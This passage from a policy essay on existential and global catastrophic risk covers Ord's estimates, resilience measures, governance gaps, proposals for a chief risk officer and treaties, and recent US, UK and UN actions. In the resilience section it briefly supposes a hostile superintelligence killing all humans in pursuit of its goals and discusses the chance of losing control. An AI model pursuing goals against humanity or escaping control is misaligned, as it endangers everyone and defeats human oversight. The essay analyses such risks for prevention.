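Reducing a factor that contributes a lot to risk also isn't necessarily a good use of money. Nobody knows how much a given sum would lower the chance of great-power war, and many governments and charities already work to prevent it. It is even uncertain how tension affects total risk, since rival states may also invest more in defences that protect against accidents. Ord himself called the idea of risk factors dangerous. Almost any good cause, including education, affects existential risk a little, so people could use the idea to justify what they already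 wanted to do and abandon neglected work on particular risks.

### Do the risks make each other worse?

Ord treats climate change as a risk factor as well as a risk. He guessed that it indirectly adds 0.1 to 1 percentage points to total risk, mainly by straining governments and using up their capacity to cooperate. If that strain accounted for a tenth of the risks from AI and engineered pandemics, it would contribute about 1.3 points, slightly more than the top of his range.

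Ord doubts that "double catastrophes" add much to the total risk. If two independent disasters each have a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. The combined risk can also be small when one disaster makes the other more likely. Ord puts the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic at 1 in 10,000. If extreme warming had a 1 in 20 chance and made that extinction ten times as likely, the combination would still contribute only about 1 in 20,000. A factor has to affect one of the large risks to matter much.

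Ord acknowledged that CSER's researchers are more worried. In their evidence to Parliament, they call it "dangerously simplistic" to look at hazards one at a time. An earthquake is a major risk only where it can destroy infrastructure. They think the harm from climate change also depends on how it combines with hunger, conflict and geoengineering.

Changes in the world economy give some support to this systemic view. Trade lets a country with a poor harvest buy grain abroad, which makes small shocks easier to survive. But much of the world now depends on a few staple crops and exporting countries, so a large shock can reach many importers at once, and governments often make shortages worse by restricting exports. The number of air passengers doubled to 4 billion a year between 2000 and 2019, giving a new disease more ways to spread. These links make joint disasters more likely than in Ord's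 example, which treats the risks as independent. If one disaster made the other ten times as likely, the chance of both in his example would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

But no one has measured how strongly the largest risks are linked. A chain of plausible connections can show how a shock might spread, but not that it would end in extinction. Ord said that he was open to seeing the scariest combinations of risks anyone could construct, and that few people had tried to construct them.

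### Resilience and its limits

GCRI's founders, Baum and Barrett, suggest two ways to make society more resilient to many catastrophes at once. One is to keep civilisation running through a disaster. Many catastrophes would close factories, stop shipping or keep workers at home, and companies with spare capacity in their supply chains could keep delivering goods. The other is to help survivors feed themselves if civilisation fails, through food stockpiles and alternative ways of growing food locally. Some resilience measures apply to far fewer risks. For example, strengthening the electricity grid against power surges would help in a solar storm or a nuclear attack, but not in a pandemic.

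Baum and Barrett point out that shared measures make planners less dependent on exact probabilities. If spare capacity cuts the risks from nuclear war and pandemics by the same fraction, its value depends on the sum of the two risks, so planners don't need to know which is larger. This helps when published estimates differ by factors of thousands. The advantage disappears when a funder has to choose between spare capacity and AI safety, because that choice requires comparing the sizes of the risks.

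Resilience doesn't help if a catastrophe kills everyone immediately. Baum and Barrett's examples are a physics experiment that destroys the Earth and a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) that kills all humans in pursuit of its goals. They say only a small portion of global catastrophic risks would cause immediate extinction. That may be true if each risk counts equally, but by Ord's estimates AI alone accounts for about 60% of total existential risk. Resilience might help with part of that share, because some AI catastrophes would be slower or leave survivors.

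Superintelligence also presents the hardest risk-risk trade-off. If its goals were safe, it might prevent other catastrophes, so Baum and Barrett argue that a decision to launch one should depend partly on how dangerous the world would be without it. Ord's figures imply a risk of about 7.4% this century from everything except AI. Suppose a safe superintelligence would eliminate all of that risk and the only alternative was never to build one. Launching would then lower total risk this century only if the chance of losing control was below 7.4%. Ord guesses that this chance is 20%.

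Changing either assumption could reverse the answer. If developers could make the system safer by waiting ten years, they would face the other risks for only that long, which favours delay. If a less careful group were about to launch its own system, refusing to launch would not avoid the AI risk. The trade-off is so sensitive to these estimates that a developer could use it to justify almost any decision.

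### Which risks gain most

Shared resilience measures would probably help most against nuclear war, because emergency foods would address its most widespread effect, famine. Stockpiles and spare capacity would also help with climate change, but foods designed for a sudden loss of sunlight would help less, since warming damages harvests gradually and unevenly. Clean energy and a shift away from animal-based diets would reduce both climate change and other environmental risks, such as biodiversity loss.

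The best shared measures for pandemics work against many diseases rather than against other kinds of catastrophe. Ord recommends better air filtration, germ-killing ultraviolet light and metagenomic sequencing, which identifies all the genetic material in a sample and so can reveal an unknown pathogen. These would work against natural and engineered diseases, including one a terrorist designed with AI's help. They would also reduce colds and flu, so they could pay for themselves even without a catastrophe. Shelters might protect a few people from a virus that reached everywhere else, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a dispute over how much new ones would add, since isolated peoples and submarine crews already provide some protection.

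Resilience helps least against a hostile superintelligence, which limits how much shared measures can reduce the portfolio's total risk. On Ord's estimates, halving the existential risks from both nuclear war and climate change would lower total risk by 0.1 percentage points, the same as cutting AI risk by a hundredth. Food resilience looks far more valuable to someone who also counts disasters that kill at least 10% of humanity, because preventing famine could keep many disasters from killing that many people.

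Of the measures that address several risks at once, easing rivalry between great powers is the most likely to reduce the risk from AI, since governments that fear falling behind have a reason to cut corners on safety. It could also lower the risks of nuclear war and biological weapons and make climate agreements easier to reach. But easing rivalry is much harder than building a food reserve.

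## Designing institutions that cover all the risks

Even a food reserve needs a government willing to pay for it, though most of the people it would protect may live in other countries. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) gives this problem as its first explanation for the world's weak defences. Six researchers working with FHI wrote the report, and Finland's foreign ministry funded it.

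### Why governments spend too little

Economists call this kind of protection a global public good, because a country that buys it for itself also provides it to everyone else. Suppose a measure costs $100 million and prevents $1 billion of expected losses, spread evenly over the world's population. A country with 1% of that population gains only $10 million, so it does better by waiting for someone else to pay. Much of the benefit also goes to later generations, who can't vote or contribute.

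People also judge very large losses badly. The Global Priorities Project cites a 1992 study in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88.

Free riding is a bigger obstacle for some risks than for others. One powerful country could deflect an asteroid for everybody, but preventing nuclear war takes cooperation from most or all countries. Solar geoengineering has the opposite problem, since one country might go ahead without the consent of the rest. A fund that shared out costs would help with asteroid deflection but would do little to stop a country from starting geoengineering on its own.

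Governments have sometimes overcome these incentives. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, came into force in 1989, and nearly every state has ratified it. The Global Priorities Project stresses that it worked without a central enforcement body. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) give much of the credit to its restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. Those restrictions penalized free riding, but they would be hard to copy for a risk like engineered pandemics, where the danger doesn't come from a few traded chemicals.

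### What existing rules cover

In a study first published through CSER in January 2020, Rhodes and Kemp mapped the governance of eight hazards and two "drivers" that make societies more vulnerable. For each one, they listed the main treaties and international organisations. They also looked at networks of scientists and campaigners where governments did little. They then judged what these arrangements covered and what they missed.

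| Hazard | What Rhodes and Kemp found | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Many treaties on arsenals, testing and the spread of weapons | Little preparation for the aftermath |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | International health rules and two weapons conventions | No inspections for biological weapons; weak national health systems |
| Climate change | UN climate convention and Paris Agreement | No plan for tipping points or extreme warming |
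| AI | Voluntary principles and expert groups | No binding law on catastrophic uses |
| Solar geoengineering | A few non-binding decisions | Almost no rules on research or use |
| Asteroid impact | Good detection and warning | Little preparation for an impact |
| Super-volcanic eruption | Networks of scientists | No organisation with a mandate; little preparation |
| Unknown risks | Scattered foresight exercises | No system for pooling the results |

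The two drivers were inequality, which no treaty governs directly, and ecological collapse, where rules are strong for ozone but weak for nitrogen and fresh water. The AI row is the most out of date, since the European Union adopted a binding AI law in 2024.

Comparing the hazards reveals gaps that a specialist in one of them could miss. By Rhodes and Kemp's figures, a super-eruption happens about once in 17,000 years and a globally catastrophic asteroid impact once in several hundred thousand. Yet asteroids have a UN committee, a warning network and a group that plans space missions, while volcanoes have mostly informal cooperation between observatories. Part of the difference is reasonable, because people may be able to deflect an asteroid but can't stop an eruption. However, being unable to stop eruptions is a reason to prepare more for their effects, which hardly anyone is doing.

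Three rows have the same omission, a plan for famine. Specialists on nuclear war, asteroids and super-eruptions all leave the resulting famine to general disaster planning. The UN office responsible for disaster planning, UNDRR, concentrates on natural hazards well below the catastrophic scale, so nobody has written the plan that all three groups rely on.

In the version of the chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Rhodes and Kemp propose five steps:

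1. Find policies that address several risks and drivers together.
2. Study how drivers and hazards interact, including where the tipping points lie.
3. Explore "tail risk treaties", under which governments would agree in advance to act much faster if warning signs of a catastrophe appeared.
4. Examine where work on one risk helps or harms work on another, and consider a coordinating body across the UN if the conflicts are real.
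5. Build up the UN's capacity for foresight and oversight.

The UN Environment Programme, which already coordinates environmental agreements, is a discouraging precedent for the fourth step. Rhodes and Kemp say it has struggled because it lacks resources. A coordinator for all catastrophic risks would have a wider remit, and it would have the same weakness unless governments gave it more money and authority.

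Rhodes and Kemp's map also doesn't show which gap a funder should fill first. A missing treaty may matter a great deal or hardly at all, and they concede that they don't know on what basis anyone could rank the gaps. They think better general preparedness is an obvious priority, but see no clear way to choose between measures for individual risks.

### From Ord's list to a chief risk officer

Ord ends *The Precipice* with a list of recommendations for policy and research. In a published reproduction of the list, 38 of the 50 items concern a single type of risk and 12 are general. One of the 38 is to raise the annual budget of the Biological Weapons Convention from $1.4 million to $80 million, in line with its chemical counterpart. When Rhodes and Kemp compared the two, the chemical weapons organisation had about 500 staff, while the biological convention had three and no power to inspect.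 Comparing the two conventions is enough to justify closing this gap, without treating all catastrophic risks as one portfolio.

Four of Ord's general recommendations concern institutions. He wants governments to explore new international bodies for reducing existential risk, and each major power to appoint a senior official responsible for existential risks that are realistically foreseeable in the next 20 years. He also wants governments to investigate giving future generations some representation in democratic institutions and making it an international crime to impose a risk of extinction deliberately or recklessly.

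The proposed crime would have to cover creating the risk, since nobody could prosecute anyone after an extinction. That makes "reckless" hard to define. An AI developer who accepted Ord's estimate of the risk from AI might be knowingly risking everyone's lives, while one who accepted a sceptic's estimate would be running an ordinary business. A court would need agreed probabilities, which the field doesn't have. Future generations are also hard to represent, because a representative can't ask them what they want. Campaigners pushed unsuccessfully for a UN ombudsman for future generations in 2012.

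Ord worked out the idea of a senior official in detail for the United Kingdom. Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*, borrows a structure that banks use to manage risk:

- Eight units of two to six civil servants would sit inside government departments and manage particular risks from day to day. One would cover AI, for example, and another the electricity grid.
- A chief risk officer would oversee the full portfolio, assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account.
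- An independent institute with a staff of 13 would audit the government's work and advise the chief risk officer.

The plan reappears in *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a longer report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The report argues that the British government's main problem is accountability more than coordination. Before Covid-19, the national risk register gave an estimate of up to 100 deaths from an emerging infectious disease, and the plan for pandemic influenza didn't mention a lockdown. No one outside the responsible departments had the job of checking whether such plans were good enough.

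Ord put the scheme's cost at £8.26 million a year, of which £4.14 million would let the chief risk officer start making changes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost Britain more than £300 billion in 2020. The scheme would therefore pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a similar loss by about 1 in 36,000. This comparison is a little too favourable, because most of what the office recommended would cost extra. *Future Proof* proposes £35 million a year just for computing power for AI safety and other socially useful research.

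They suggest that chief risk officers from different countries meet every year to compare assessments, much as central bankers do through the Bank for International Settlements. They also want Britain to build support for a Treaty on the Risks to the Future of Humanity. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a shorter paper by Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, proposes starting with light arrangements among like-minded countries such as Australia, Japan and New Zealand.

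### A single regulator for new technologies

Grant Wilson, a lawyer who worked with GCRI, proposed a stronger form of central control in 2013. *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* proposes a single treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. Wilson expected the three to merge, for instance when AI designs organisms, so that separate regulators would lose track of who was responsible for what. The treaty would also have to be global. An American physicist who wanted to clone a human had threatened to move to Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it, and developers of more dangerous technologies could do the same.

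Under the treaty, an international body of experts would have powers like those of the US Environmental Protection Agency. If the body found "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology, every member state would have to restrict it, and its developers might have to rebut the concern before continuing. If nobody could estimate the probability of a catastrophe, the experts could still require cheap precautions against the worst case. They might also ban work on certain lethal viruses until someone had proved that a vaccine worked.

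In the virus example, a precautionary ban could leave people less protected against a natural outbreak, because researchers may need to handle the virus to develop the vaccine. A body that judged only the risks of new technologies would tend to overlook the risks that those technologies reduce. Wilson's treaty also leaves out nuclear war and climate change, so it would cover only part of the portfolio.

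### What to share and what to keep separate

There are good reasons for separate regimes, since an inspector who is good at monitoring one risk would have little to offer on the others. Nuclear inspectors deal with a small number of governments and with materials that are hard to make. Biological research happens in thousands of ordinary laboratories, and the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, which is one reason negotiators failed to agree on inspections in the early 2000s. Astronomers issue asteroid warnings, and a few companies build the most advanced AI.

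CSER's own researchers are cautious about centralising. In their evidence to Parliament, Avin and colleagues advised Britain to consider political power, inclusiveness, adaptiveness and brittleness before supporting a single institution for a new technology. A central body might have more influence over governments, but it might also be slow to change its rules, and a mistake or political deadlock there would affect everything it governed. If separate bodies shared the work, one could fail without the others failing too. A world authority strong enough to enforce all the rules could also become a permanent tyranny.

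Fragmentation also causes problems. Rhodes and Kemp found that targets for nitrogen pollution were scattered across half a dozen agreements, which seems to have held back progress. But separate institutions can still work together. The World Health Organization, the world animal health body and the UN's food agency run a joint early-warning system for diseases that pass between animals and people.

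Most of these scholars want something similar on a larger scale, sharing foresight, risk assessment, priority-setting and resilience while leaving inspections, licensing and scientific monitoring to specialists. Avin and colleagues, for example, want governments to scan for emerging threats across risk areas as well as within them, and to strengthen systems that many risks threaten, such as power and food. Only Wilson wants one body to regulate as well.

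Priority-setting is the least developed of the four functions, although it is the one that most needs someone to look at every risk. Ord's chief risk officer could tell a minister to take a risk seriously, but would control only about £4 million and couldn't move money between departments. The proposals cover who should write the assessment in much more detail than who should act on it when two ministers want the same money.

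### Whose priorities?

Anyone who got that power would need values as well as probabilities. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object that existential risk studies is too small and unrepresentative to supply those values. Carla Zoe Cremer was then at FHI, and Luke Kemp is the CSER researcher who helped map the gaps in governance.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's most influential work rests on three uncommon beliefs: that people should explore becoming "posthuman" through technology, that the best outcome contains the most total well-being, and that effects on the far future usually matter most. They point out that Nick Bostrom's original definition of existential catastrophe would include a future in which people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Few people would consider that as bad as nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp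 also worry that talk of extinction could justify dangerous emergency measures, and that a few very rich donors fund much of the research. They want a wider range of researchers and more democratic deliberation about policy.

Limited evidence suggests that these three beliefs are rare. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, a broad group that includes utilitarians, and another in which 90% of the 760 transhumanists who responded were men. Neither survey measured how much the public cares about preventing extinction, and people can care a great deal about it without holding any of the three beliefs.

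Still, their objection is strong when a government divides a budget. Nuclear war could rank near the top or the bottom, depending partly on whether disasters with survivors count. That is largely a choice about values, and an expert office shouldn't make it alone. The objection is weaker against shared foresight or food reserves, which people with very different values could support. Kemp evidently thinks this criticism is compatible with asking the UN to do more.

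Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley offer a way to avoid the dispute in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They are sympathetic to concern for the far future, but think a democratic government can't base policy on an argument that would demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive. They instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies use to decide whether a road safety rule is worth its cost. They estimate that a set of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

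A rough calculation shows why that could pass the test. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.8 million in 2021. If the catastrophe would kill 60% of about 330 million Americans, lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save an average of 198,000 lives, worth about $2.3 trillion before any discounting. That is almost six times the cost, so the measures would break even with only about a sixth of the expected reduction. The estimate excludes foreigners and future generations.

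If this is right, free riding can't fully explain why the United States spends so little, because the benefits to Americans alone would justify the cost of the measures. Free riding is a much better explanation for low spending by a small country, whose citizens would receive only a small share of the benefits.

The reply addresses only half of the objection, though. It replaces the field's contested values with ones that governments already use, but it still relies on probability estimates, and most of the people who have made them belong to the same small field. The 0.1-point reduction is Shulman and Thornley's judgement, and no experiment could check it. Cost-benefit analysis would also support less than some longtermists want. For example, shelters that could preserve a few thousand people do little for the average taxpayer, and Shulman and Thornley suggest justifying these by appealing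 to voters' altruism.

### What governments have done

The United States has come closest to adopting a shared assessment. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. The act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, and to plan how to meet civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe. The research organisation RAND carried out the first assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND's researchers concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade.

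This is much of what the field asked for, including coverage of risks from volcanoes to AI. But the Act doesn't tie budgets to the findings, and it requires a new assessment only every ten years. RAND finished its work before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026, and the official assessment of AI risk could be a decade old before the Act requires a new one.

Britain considered Ord's design and adopted a weaker one. In December 2021 a House of Lords committee, whose members included CSER's co-founder Martin Rees, published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. According to a notice on WiredGov, the committee called for an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer, who would set standards and audit the country's readiness. The UK Government replied that it would consider both ideas as part of wider reforms. Its Resilience Framework of December 2022 left individual departments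 in charge of individual risks and created a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office, who lacks the independence that Ord thought essential.

The UN disaster office that Rhodes and Kemp criticised, UNDRR, has begun to study larger dangers. It worked with CSER and the International Science Council (ISC), which represents scientific bodies worldwide, on a 2025 review of global catastrophic and existential risks. The review may improve what the office knows, but it doesn't give it new powers. Member states also adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations in 2024. The General Assembly has set up new scientific panels one risk at a time, voting in 2024 for a panel on the effects of nuclear war and in 2025 for one on AI.

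Several single-risk measures on Ord's list have lapsed or been reversed. He wanted the United States and Russia to renew New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons. They extended it in 2021 for five years, the only extension it allowed, and it expired in February 2026 without a successor. He also wanted the United States to rejoin the Paris Agreement, which it did in 2021 before leaving again in January 2026. A better assessment of all the risks would not have prevented either outcome, because the governments understood the risks well enough and chose to give up the agreements.

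The strongest new proposals cover only AI. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three plans before the US Congress, none of which is law. All three would set up an AI regulator within the Commerce Department, with evaluations of advanced models and the power to stop dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's version would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

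These powers go far beyond anything in the 2022 Act, and they fit most portfolio scholars' preference for having a specialist body do the licensing. But specialist bodies have difficulty with risks that overlap. An AI regulator could block a model that helps terrorists design a pathogen, but it would have no authority over the companies that make DNA to order. Some other office would have to notice that screening those orders might prevent more harm for the same money. Only one law requires officials to consider both risks together, and it requires this once a decade.
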